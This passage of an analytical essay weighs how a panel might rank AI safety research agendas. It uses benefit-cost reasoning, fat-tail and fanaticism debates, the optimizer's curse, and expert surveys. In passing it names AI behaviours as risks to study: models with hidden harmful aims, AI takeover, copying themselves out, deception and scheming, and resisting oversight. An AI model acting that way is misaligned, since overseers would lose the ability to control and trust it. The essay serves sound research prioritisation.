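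The study provides little evidence about three of the four agendas. It left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks, and it did not test security of model weights. It calls alignment theory counterproductive, but uses the term to mean verbal arguments about how future AI will behave. The correlations show that such arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, but they aren't evidence about whether mathematical work would succeed. The models tested are also long out of date, and Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

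By 2026, attention had turned from benchmark scores to computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose of each computing job so that auditors can separate capabilities research from everything else. An interpretability tool that finds both hidden aims and ordinary training errors would be hard to classify. The distinction matters in the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), where committing computing power to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

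A panel could express a spillover as lost preparation time. Suppose the risk of takeover is 5%, and a $100 million interpretability program removes 0.2% of that risk, or 0.01 percentage points. Suppose also that having a year less to prepare would add one percentage point of risk. The program's benefit would then disappear if it brought dangerous systems forward by just under four days. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the panel would have to judge which discoveries developers could use to train better models.

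### Safeguards that bring releases forward

A safeguard can work as intended and still increase total risk. Drivers who trust their brakes may drive faster, and AI developers who trust their safeguards may release a dangerous model sooner or to more people. This response is called *risk compensation*.

A hypothetical model carries a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophic misuse if only vetted customers can use it, and a 1% chance if anyone can. A new safeguard stops 80% of misuse, so the risk of a general release falls to 0.2%. If the developer would have released the model to everyone anyway, the safeguard cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%. But if the developer opens the model to everyone only because of the safeguard, the risk doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. On these figures, the safeguard lowers expected risk if the developer had more than about an 11% chance of going ahead without it.

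One reply is that this condition is easy to meet, because a developer with close competitors will often release its model regardless. The argument about who gains from safety supports this reply. If developers bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, fear of one is not holding them back much, so reducing the danger will not speed them up much. Risk compensation should be strongest for harms that cost the developer money, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

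The benefit of safety research also depends on who controls the pace of development. In Gan's model, a regulator divides computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater, without changing when new capabilities arrive. A developer free to respond to better safety by moving faster would give up part of that gain.

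Another reply is that earlier release gives people useful services sooner, which a Copenhagen-style panel would count as a benefit. But if the panel thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as human extinction, a slightly earlier release is unlikely to make up for much added risk.

Weight security might instead slow developers down if, as Christiano argues, the threat of theft makes a pause dangerous. An author who discounts every agenda by the same percentage for risk compensation would miss this difference and leave the ranking unchanged.

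### False reassurance

Risk compensation is most dangerous when a safeguard is weaker than the developer believes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has harmful hidden aims, and a test would catch 60% of such models without raising false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it has harmful aims is about 4.3%. A developer that thinks the test catches 95% of such models would put that chance at about 0.6%. If the developer releases models when it thinks this chance is below 1%, it will release a model that it should have held back.

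Ren and colleagues describe a milder case. BBQ, a test for social bias, includes ambiguous questions that invite stereotypes and, for comparison, questions with a clear right answer. Scores on the clear questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capabilities, yet developers such as Google DeepMind reported better scores on those questions as progress on safety.

Evaluations and interpretability are the most exposed to this problem, because they mainly produce information about whether a model is safe. An assessment paper on either should estimate both how often the method finds a fault and how often a dangerous model would pass. Funding outside assessors should help, since they have less reason than the developer to want a model to pass, but they can miss the same faults if they use the same methods.

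### When AI systems do the research

Much of the research a panel might fund today could soon be far cheaper. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It estimated that AI-led research and development used about 12% of its research computing in a July week when safety work used 6%. METR later found that AI is speeding up research at the company, which makes further automation more likely.

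A funder may gain nothing by waiting for AI to make research cheaper, because everyone else could buy the cheaper research too. If AI systems could do equally good work for a tenth of the price in two years, the $100 million that buys 200 researcher-years today would buy 2,000. But if the field's total research also became ten times as large, and each doubling still did equal good, an extra researcher-year would do only a tenth as much good as before. The two effects would cancel, and the funder would have risked the danger coming first for no benefit. Coefficient Giving adds that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money received now is worth more to them than money received in two years.

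Some work funded now would still lose value if AI systems could later do research cheaply. If a grant pays for a result in 2027 that AI systems would produce for almost nothing in 2028, it delivers the result only one year earlier. That may be enough to justify funding evaluations or weight security, which can protect people during that year. The extra year is worth much less for theory that nobody will use until the 2030s.

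Other early work could become more valuable, particularly work that helps people check what AI systems produce. Suppose AI systems produce the equivalent of 2,000 researcher-years of safety research, but people can verify, and so safely use, only 10% of it, or 200 researcher-years. A $20 million project that raised that share to 15% would add 100 usable researcher-years, while the same money spent on human researchers today would buy 40. The project would have to finish before the AI systems did most of this research, so it would be among the first things to fund.

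This kind of research may also advance AI capabilities. *Scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge, is one of the areas where Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capabilities, 77.7% on one benchmark and 88.8% on the other. A method that appears to make AI research easier to check may only make the AI better at answering questions. Researchers proposing a method could test for this by planting errors in AI-written research and comparing how many of the errors people catch with and without the method, using the same AI model both times.

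## Tiny probabilities, huge stakes and noisy estimates

A panel estimating the value of AI safety research has to multiply small probabilities by enormous harms. It could easily confuse the probability that AI causes a catastrophe with the probability that one grant prevents it. Many experts, including the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, do not think the first probability is tiny, but the second is tiny on almost any estimate. If the risk is 10% and a $100 million grant removes 0.1% of that risk, the grant has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A $10,000 donation to the same research has a one-in-100-million chance.

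The size of this second probability depends partly on how finely one divides the spending. Suppose a $1 billion program would lower the chance of extinction by one in 1,000, and 10,000 donors pay $100,000 each. Each donor lowers the chance by one in 10 million. A panel that ignored every effect smaller than one in 100,000 would approve the program but reject each donation that funds it.

### When the expected loss has no limit

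The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the multiplication breaks down altogether. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) develops his *dismal theorem*, with global warming as the main example. The theorem rests on three premises.

1. **Extreme outcomes have a fat tail.** People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of observations. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width makes extreme outcomes more likely than a single bell curve would suggest. Their probability still falls as they get worse, but slowly.
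2. **Utility falls without limit.** As consumption approaches zero, people's welfare falls toward minus infinity. At a common level of risk aversion (η = 2), each further halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss.
3. **Everything is at stake.** An earthquake in one city leaves the rest of the world's wealth alone, but climate change could damage all of it, so nothing puts a secure floor under the loss.

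Data on ordinary outcomes can't show how fat the tail is. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two probability curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but they give different probabilities for higher levels of warming.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (normal curve) | Fat tail (Pareto curve) |
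|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

Suppose the chance of a disaster that halves consumption *n* times is proportional to 1/*n*³, and the loss is proportional to 2ⁿ. A disaster with twenty halvings is eight times less likely than one with ten, but about 1,000 times worse, so it adds about 130 times as much to the expected loss. Worse disasters add even more, so the total grows without limit. If each additional halving instead made a disaster four times less likely, each disaster would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

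Formally, the theorem is about how much consumption people would give up now to be sure of one more unit in the future. That amount grows without limit as the lowest possible level of consumption approaches zero. Weitzman did not think anyone would pay an infinite sum, so he set a floor under consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. If that value is 1,000 times consumption per person, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to escape a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it is 100 times, the same formula gives about 33%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

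Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis, though he found climate change more worrying. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions. AI has no such record, so by his test it looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who created the DICE climate model, accepted the mathematics but thought the premises rarely hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he first disputes the assumption about utility, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. If that were right, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the millionth power. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive,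 so near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely so.

He also argues that the relevant sum is infinite only if the tail is very fat. In his simplified version, risk aversion must exceed the tail's exponent by more than one, where a lower exponent means a fatter tail. He estimated the exponent at about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With an exponent of 3, the sum would be infinite only if risk aversion were above 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

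We can infer little about AI from this evidence, partly because no data set can include human extinction. Also, a country whose economy collapses can still import food, receive aid and send refugees abroad, but no country could do this if the whole world collapsed.

Nordhaus's point about policy matters more to a panel, because he argues that an infinite expected loss does not imply an infinite benefit from spending money. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to how much to spend on defense, even if they account for most of the expected loss. An assessment paper on AI safety therefore has to show that the research would work in the worst scenarios, not just that those scenarios are bad.

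Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in 2009. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, he points out that Nordhaus's own climate models use the kind of utility function that Nordhaus was calling unrealistic. If changing that function changes the answer so much, Weitzman argues, the models' conclusions were never secure. He later called infinity "a side show". Analysts can remove it with a floor on consumption or a cutoff on the tail, but the result then depends on where they put the floor or the cutoff.

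In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested whether estimates of the damage from carbon emissions have tails fat enough to make the expected damage infinite. The estimates from two of the three climate models did not have such tails, but those from the third did at low discount rates.

### An infinite benefit in every row

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, a grant that lowers its probability by two in a million has an infinite benefit-cost ratio. So does a grant that lowers it by one in a trillion, whatever either costs. Malaria prevention also has an infinite ratio if there is any chance that a child it saves will grow up to prevent extinction. Every row of the table then shows the same ratio, so the panel can't use it to rank the options.

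The panel could break the tie by comparing how much each grant lowers the probability of extinction per dollar, which gives the same order as assigning extinction any finite value. But any chance of preventing extinction would still rank above preventing any finite harm. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would rank above the certain prevention of a pandemic that would kill a billion people.

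A better approach is to test how much the ranking depends on the most extreme outcomes. Nordhaus describes planners who design building rules for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes to see whether the best rule stops changing. A panel could similarly raise the largest loss it counts and see whether the ranking stops changing. Suppose evaluations reduce by one in 10,000 the chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, and equally costly work on alignment theory reduces the chance of extinction by five in a million. The table shows the expected lives saved as the panel raises that limit.

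| Largest loss the panel counts | Evaluations | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million lives | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1 billion lives | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 8 billion lives (everyone alive) | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 800 billion lives (with future people) | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |

Alignment theory moves ahead once the panel counts losses above 2 billion lives. It stays ahead as the panel counts larger losses, although its estimated benefit keeps changing. Panelists could still agree on this ranking even if they disagree about whether extinction is 1 or 100 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

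### Chasing tiny chances of vast value

Finite values can also cause trouble if they are large enough. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps going. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

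Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades, however small the probability, *fanaticism* or recklessness. In a related puzzle, *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. A grant applicant could make the same kind of pitch by promising a tiny chance of saving trillions of future lives.

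Beckstead and Thomas prove that one must accept every trade, refuse one however large its prize grows, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A panel can hardly choose the last option, because a ranked list assumes that A belongs above C.

Taking every trade leads to an obsession with infinity. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any sure thing must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite prize. If an applicant could persuade such a panel that a project had one chance in 10³⁰ of giving humanity an infinite future, the panel would rank it above every project with a finite benefit. Recklessness also implies that some gambles are better than every prize they could yield, so a person would always want to trade their winnings for another turn.

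The usual way to refuse a trade is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose 10 billion happy years is already close to the ceiling, and you can choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The ceiling can make the first bet better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

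A ceiling also makes the value of a grant depend on things it can't affect. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses ancient Egypt as an example. If the world's total value is already near its limit, saving a life today adds little, so a panel might need to know how well the Egyptians lived before it could rank research projects. Wilkinson concludes that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it.

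Another way to refuse is to ignore very small probabilities, but the simple version of this rule fails even for ordinary projects. A malaria program might save about 20,000 lives, but the chance that it saves exactly 20,113 could be below any reasonable threshold. The same is true of every other exact number, so a panel following the rule would ignore the whole program. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties. The repaired rule has an odd result near the threshold. A project whose chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold ranks no higher than one whose chance of creating a single good life is just above it.

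However, the repaired rule would not dismiss AI safety if the chance of extinction is 10%. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the rule ignores almost none of that 10%, so a grant that lowers the chance to 9.99% gets nearly full credit. The same grant gets no credit if the panel looks only at the difference it makes, which is a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge benefit, and sets the threshold at one in 1,000. So a panel that wants to ignore tiny probabilities has to decide whether it means the probability of extinction or the probability that the grant makes a difference.

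AI safety grants also have far better odds than the devil's last ticket. A panel could accept chances of one in a million and still refuse chances of one in 10²¹. Any threshold has the drawbacks just described, but if it is low enough, the odd results near it arise only in cases that no funder is likely to face.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

A panel that distrusts all these probabilities might try to do without them by using the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that this is usually a terrible rule for regulators. It ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and how much people give up to avoid it, so anyone who followed it consistently would never get into a car.

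Sunstein thinks the rule can make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities to the outcomes and the worst of them is catastrophic. The case is strongest if avoiding the catastrophe requires giving up little, and much weaker if it requires giving up enormous gains, which a new technology may offer along with the risk of disaster. Both points apply to AI. Some people deny that probabilities are ever unavailable, since a person can always say which of two bets they would prefer.

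Even where Sunstein's conditions hold, maximin can't rank research projects by their effect on the world. The worst outcome is still extinction whether a funder grants $100 million for interpretability, grants it for weight security, or keeps the money. Research makes that outcome less likely, but maximin ignores likelihood. The rule is better suited to a choice that removes an outcome entirely, such as a decision not to build a dangerous machine.

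The panel could instead apply maximin to each project's benefit in different futures. In the earlier example with two futures, the lowest benefit per dollar was 1 for evaluations, 6 for weight security and 0 for alignment theory, so maximin ranks weight security first and alignment theory last. But if the panel adds a future in which a developer's own AI system takes over without any theft, and weight security returns nothing there, it ties with alignment theory for last place. With enough futures, every project returns nothing in at least one of them, and they all tie. The ranking therefore depends on which futures the panel thought to include.

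### Why the top of the list disappoints

The panel therefore still needs estimates, but the top-ranked estimate will tend to be too high even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose 30 proposals all truly return $10 per dollar, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of $5, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between $5 and $15. The highest estimate will be about $20 on average, twice the true return, because the proposal with the largest overestimate ranks first. With only four proposals, the highest will still be about $15 on average.

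Two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The more options a panel compares and the noisier the estimates, the more its first choice will tend to disappoint. Their remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a project's value and combine it with a *prior*, which describes what the panel would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves:

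Corrected value = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose projects of this kind return $10 per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 5 and therefore a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 25. The panel has a high but very uncertain estimate for project A and a lower but more reliable one for project B.

| | Project A | Project B |
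|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit per dollar | 40 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 20 | 2.5 |
| Weight on the estimate (*w*) | 25 ÷ 425 = 0.06 | 25 ÷ 31.25 = 0.8 |
| Corrected benefit per dollar | 11.8 | 18 |

The correction reverses the order. The estimate for A is so unreliable that it would have to be above 146 to put A ahead of B. A still has about a 12% chance of being the better project.

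If both estimates had the same error, the correction would move them toward 10 in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The correction matters most when some estimates are much more reliable than others, which is likely for a list that includes both weight security and alignment theory.

The correction also offers an answer to Pascal's mugger. Suppose the error is always half as large as the estimate, as it is for A. The correction then reduces an estimate of 20 to 12, an estimate of 100 to 10.9, and an estimate of 1,000 to 10.1. When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, promising a bigger benefit eventually makes the project look worse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued along these lines in 2011 in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. *Pascal's mugging* quotes a similar idea from an early online discussion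 of the puzzle, a 2007 comment in which the economist Robin Hanson mentions proposals to give a low prior probability to situations in which many people get hurt.

This answer relies on the thin tail of the bell curve. Under a prior with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, a true return of 100 is practically impossible. Returns on research vary far more than that, so a bell curve on a logarithmic scale is probably a better model. Suppose half of all projects return less than 10, and about two-thirds return between 3 and 32. A panel then receives an estimate of 1,000, like the one for research on reflecting sunlight, and thinks it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. After correction, the project's median return is 25, but its expected return is about 43 because there is still a 9% chance that the true figure is above 100. The panel would therefore rank the project below a proven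 one that returns 35 if it used the median, but above it if it used the expected return.

### Where a prior could come from

For AI safety research, the prior would be partly a guess. One source is the record of research in other fields, such as work on crop yields, but it is a doubtful guide to research that has to be ready before an unprecedented danger arises. A funder could also compare the results of its past grants with what the applicants promised. This would show how often projects produce a working method or persuade a developer to use it, but not whether they prevented a catastrophe.

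A third source is the set of estimates in front of the panel. Suppose the estimates for 30 proposals have a standard deviation of 13, and the panel thinks their errors have a standard deviation of 12. Because variances add, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 5 (13² = 12² + 5²). This result is sensitive to the assumed size of the errors. An error standard deviation of 11 would give about 7, and one of 13 would mean that the proposals were all equally good. Four agendas are too few for the method to work.

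The choice of prior can decide the ranking. Project A returns to first place if the prior's standard deviation is raised from 5 to above about 14, or its mean from 10 to above about 18. The panel also has to judge how large the errors are, and grant applicants have a reason to understate them. If B's error were actually 20, the same as A's, B's corrected value would be 10.6 and A would come first. Separate estimates from several people would help the panel check the errors, although people who share a mistaken assumption can agree closely and still be wrong.

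### Whether the correction penalizes new ideas

New kinds of research have the least evidence behind them, so the correction moves their estimates the most. A panel that applied it to every proposal might keep funding familiar work and never find out whether anything else was better. This objection is serious for AI safety because today's methods may not work on much more capable systems.

The correction can also favor new work, because it raises low estimates. If A and B both had estimates of 0, with the same errors as before, their corrected values would be 9.4 and 2, and A, the less familiar project, would rank higher. The correction adjusts for doubt about a project's chance of success and its payoff, but it doesn't penalize a project for being likely to fail. If a panel knew that a project had exactly a 1% chance of returning $2,000 per dollar, the expected return would be $20 per dollar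 and there would be nothing to correct.

Supporters of new work could also argue that it should get a wider prior, because most new ideas achieve little and a few achieve a great deal. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 5 to 20 raises the corrected value of A to 25, well above B. This is a reasonable argument for alignment theory, but the panel should choose the prior before it sees the estimate, so that nobody can widen the prior until a favoured project comes out ahead.

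A panel can also pay to reduce the error. Suppose it has $100 million to spend on either A or B, and a study could reveal the true return on A before it chooses. The study would usually confirm that B is better, but sometimes it would show that A is better, and the panel would fund A instead. The study would therefore raise the expected benefit by about $23 million. A less informative study would be worth less. The study is valuable because the return on A is uncertain, so a project that ranks low for lack of evidence can still be a good candidate for a small first grant.

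## Who sits on the panel and how their judgments are combined

With so little direct evidence, a panel on AI safety would rely heavily on its members' judgment, so its ranking would depend on who they were. Critics made the same complaint about the first Copenhagen Consensus panel in 2004, even though it had much better evidence to work with.

### Economists or specialists

Sachs objected that the panel included no natural scientists or public-health specialists, and that economists had written nine of the ten background papers. He thought the members, apart from Robert Fogel, were mostly known for work on other subjects, and they had only a few weeks to consider the papers. He preferred models such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has brought together hundreds of specialists since 1988, or a World Health Organization commission he had chaired, in which more than 100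 people worked for two years.

The panel rated an expansion of basic health services only "fair". Sachs suspected that inexperience had affected the ranking, since the obstacles may have looked more daunting to people who had never worked in health. A simpler explanation is that the papers estimated much lower benefit-cost ratios for basic health services, which Stokey reports as 2.5 to 5.8, compared with 43 for HIV/AIDS control and 39 for malaria control.

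The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted a still broader panel, with ecologists, social scientists and philosophers who could challenge what he saw as the "one dollar, one vote" principle of cost-benefit analysis. Lomborg replied that the panel was deliberately limited to economists. Experts on malaria or the climate know their own fields, but he thought only economists were trained to choose between the two problems. The Copenhagen Consensus Center gave much the same reason for its 2009 climate panel, whose members it chose as specialists in analyzing costs and benefits.

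Lomborg's reply is persuasive about comparing the figures but not about the figures themselves. Economists on an AI safety panel would notice if two papers used different discount rates, just as the 2004 panel corrected the value placed on a life. But if an author gave an interpretability method a 20% chance of working, the economists could not tell whether 2% was more realistic.

John Quiggin objected to Lomborg's choice of economists. He thought the members were generally on the right and, where they had stated a view, opposed to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. One of them, Thomas Schelling, had been the first to argue that money for climate policy would do more good as foreign aid. Quiggin named Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen, Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz as obvious candidates whom Lomborg had left out. In a 2004 post, *Copenhagen Consensus*, he made clear that he thought Lomborg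 had picked a like-minded group that would reach the desired conclusion without being told to.

The choice of paper authors and critics matters as much as the choice of panel members. According to Quiggin, the education paper's author and critics all favored a kind of study that finds little benefit from spending more on schools. Other economists had evidence for smaller classes, but the papers did not discuss that debate. Schelling later said the panel was given only drastic climate proposals, and that he would have ranked a more modest one higher. An AI safety agenda could likewise come last because its author proposed an extravagant version of it.

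Quiggin's complaint also affects how a panel's agreement should be interpreted. Stokey writes that the organizers hoped to interpret agreement as a reflection of economic science. But people chosen for their similar views would agree too, and one panel's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A second panel, chosen by someone else, could help. The closest thing to one was in 2012, when readers of the online magazine *Slate* ranked the proposals themselves. They agreed with the economists on many points, including the value of nutrition, but ranked family planning first, though it was not in the economists' top 16.

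In AI safety, the people who know an agenda best usually work on it, so a high rank would help pay their salaries. The Copenhagen format leaves the ranking to outsiders, but in a small field the experts who critique each paper may also have a stake. For example, an evaluations researcher who finds fault with the interpretability paper could lower that agenda's rank and leave more money for evaluations.

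### The closest thing to a ranking

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) ranked areas of technical research on AI safety and security using specialists' ratings. It divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers chosen as examples of work in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. Each picked the categories they knew and rated areas within them, giving 546 assessments in all, or about ten per person and five per area.

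Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The *tractability* statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These were the top five areas.

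| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
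| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Four of the five places depend on the opinions of three or four people. All three who rated the top area's importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have come third, and a 3 from one of them would have put it sixth.

Another nine areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability.

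| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain and the development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
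| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know (eliciting latent knowledge) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Training stronger models with help from weaker ones (iterated distillation and amplification) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Most of these concern security, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programs for them, lasting two to five years. That may be right, but a rater might score tractability low either because $10 million seems too little or because they doubt that any sum would help. A funder with $100 million would need to know which reason applied.

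O'Brien and colleagues say that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but their published list of the 15 most promising areas contains the 15 with the highest product of the two scores. It includes the area in 11th place, on safety when several AI systems interact, which scored 3.86 for tractability, and the area in 12th, on how language models reason, which scored 3.5. It leaves out two areas that meet the cutoff, in 16th and 19th place.

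Another 29 areas have no score because fewer than three people rated them on at least one of the two questions. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The 29 also include ways to limit the concentration of power, a concern of most safety leaders surveyed in 2026, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which METR has since studied at Anthropic. A reader who sees only the ranked table could easily assume that experts had a low opinion of these areas.

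### Where the four agendas come out

The survey did not rate interpretability or alignment theory as a whole, but some of the areas it rated clearly belong to one of the four agendas. The table shows how those areas rank among the 76 with a score.

| Agenda | Area in the survey | Promise | Place | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 2 | 3 |
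| Evaluations | Cyberattack abilities | 19.13 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 13 | 7–8 |
| Interpretability | How a model's internal workings develop in training | 12.32 | 50 | 7–8 |
| Interpretability | Theoretical foundations | 11.57 | 55 | 7–8 |
| Interpretability | Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 10.86 | 60 | 6–7 |
| Weight security | Security of model weights and encryption keys | 14.63 | 31 | 4 |
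| Alignment theory | Decision theory and rational agency | 11.84 | 53 | 10 |
| Alignment theory | Reasoning by agents that are part of the world they reason about | 10.96 | 59 | 11 |

Evaluations rank first either way, but the order of interpretability and weight security depends on how one groups the areas. The best of the four interpretability areas scores 17.5, well above weight security, while the average of the four is 13.1, below weight security. A funder who can choose projects within an agenda should care more about the best area. A panel that ranks "interpretability" as a single item has to decide which projects the term covers.

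These rankings are also very uncertain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a middling figure for this survey, an average of four ratings has a standard error of 0.5. The score for weight security could easily be 2.8 points higher or lower, putting it anywhere from about 14th to 52nd place.

The ratings may also be biased, because each area had different raters and most presumably worked in or near it. Specialists who were one point too generous on both questions could lift their area from 67th place (averages of 3 and 3) to 19th (averages of 4 and 4). O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. The modest scores for alignment theory suggest that respondents did not all promote their own field, although someone who rated decision theory may have worked on another kind of theory.

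### Why the score is not benefit per dollar

Multiplying the survey's answers does not give an expected benefit, although the survey resembles a benefit-per-dollar ranking. Its questions cover how much a solution would help and how far a fixed sum would go, and the question about money correctly concerns additional spending.

The main reason is that agreement measures how sure someone is, but a panel needs to know the size of the effect. Suppose solving one problem would prevent an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and solving another would prevent a disaster that would kill 1 billion. An expert could strongly agree that solving either problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and so give both a 5, even though the second benefit is a million times as large as the first.

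The scale is also too short. The highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest, while experts' estimates of a single project's chance of success can differ by a factor of hundreds, as they did for solar cells. The numbers assigned to the answers are also arbitrary. An area with scores of 5 and 1 has a product of 5, so it ranks above an area with scores of 2 and 2, whose product is 4. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 and 1, and the order would reverse. In the survey, this change would move work on how language models reason from 12th place to 14th.

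The two questions are also mismatched, because the first is about completely solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions to use, while the second is about making measurable progress, which may fall far short of a solution. In the option template, the first assumes that people will adopt the result (*a* = 1), and the second provides little information about the probability of success (*p*). An area could therefore score very well even if $10 million would buy many good papers but no solution.

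The score also leaves out harm. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might help developers build more capable models. A panel could subtract such an effect from an estimated benefit, but not from a product of agreement scores.

O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional, and it seems right to use them that way. The survey is decent evidence that specialists saw practical testing and monitoring as a better use of the next $10 million than abstract theory, but it can't show whether the difference is twofold or a hundredfold. It also predates much of the recent progress in AI, and its list left out 16 research directions that respondents suggested.

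### Priorities without an order

Governments and companies have found it easier to agree on a list of research problems than on a ranking. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it from earlier overviews of the field and revised it over several rounds of comments. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It describes dozens of problems in these areas but doesn't rank them or give their costs.

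The organizers of the Singapore Conference on AI had hoped to achieve more than they did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal and calls the result a living document.

A second conference, in May 2026, produced a new edition with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also identifies three critical priorities: dealing with the growth in misuse, making models with freely downloadable weights safer, and finding ways to test and control AI systems that resist oversight. But it does not rank those three, and each covers many projects. The conclusion reports both a high level of agreement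 on priorities and some disagreement among contributors about how to prioritize the research objectives.

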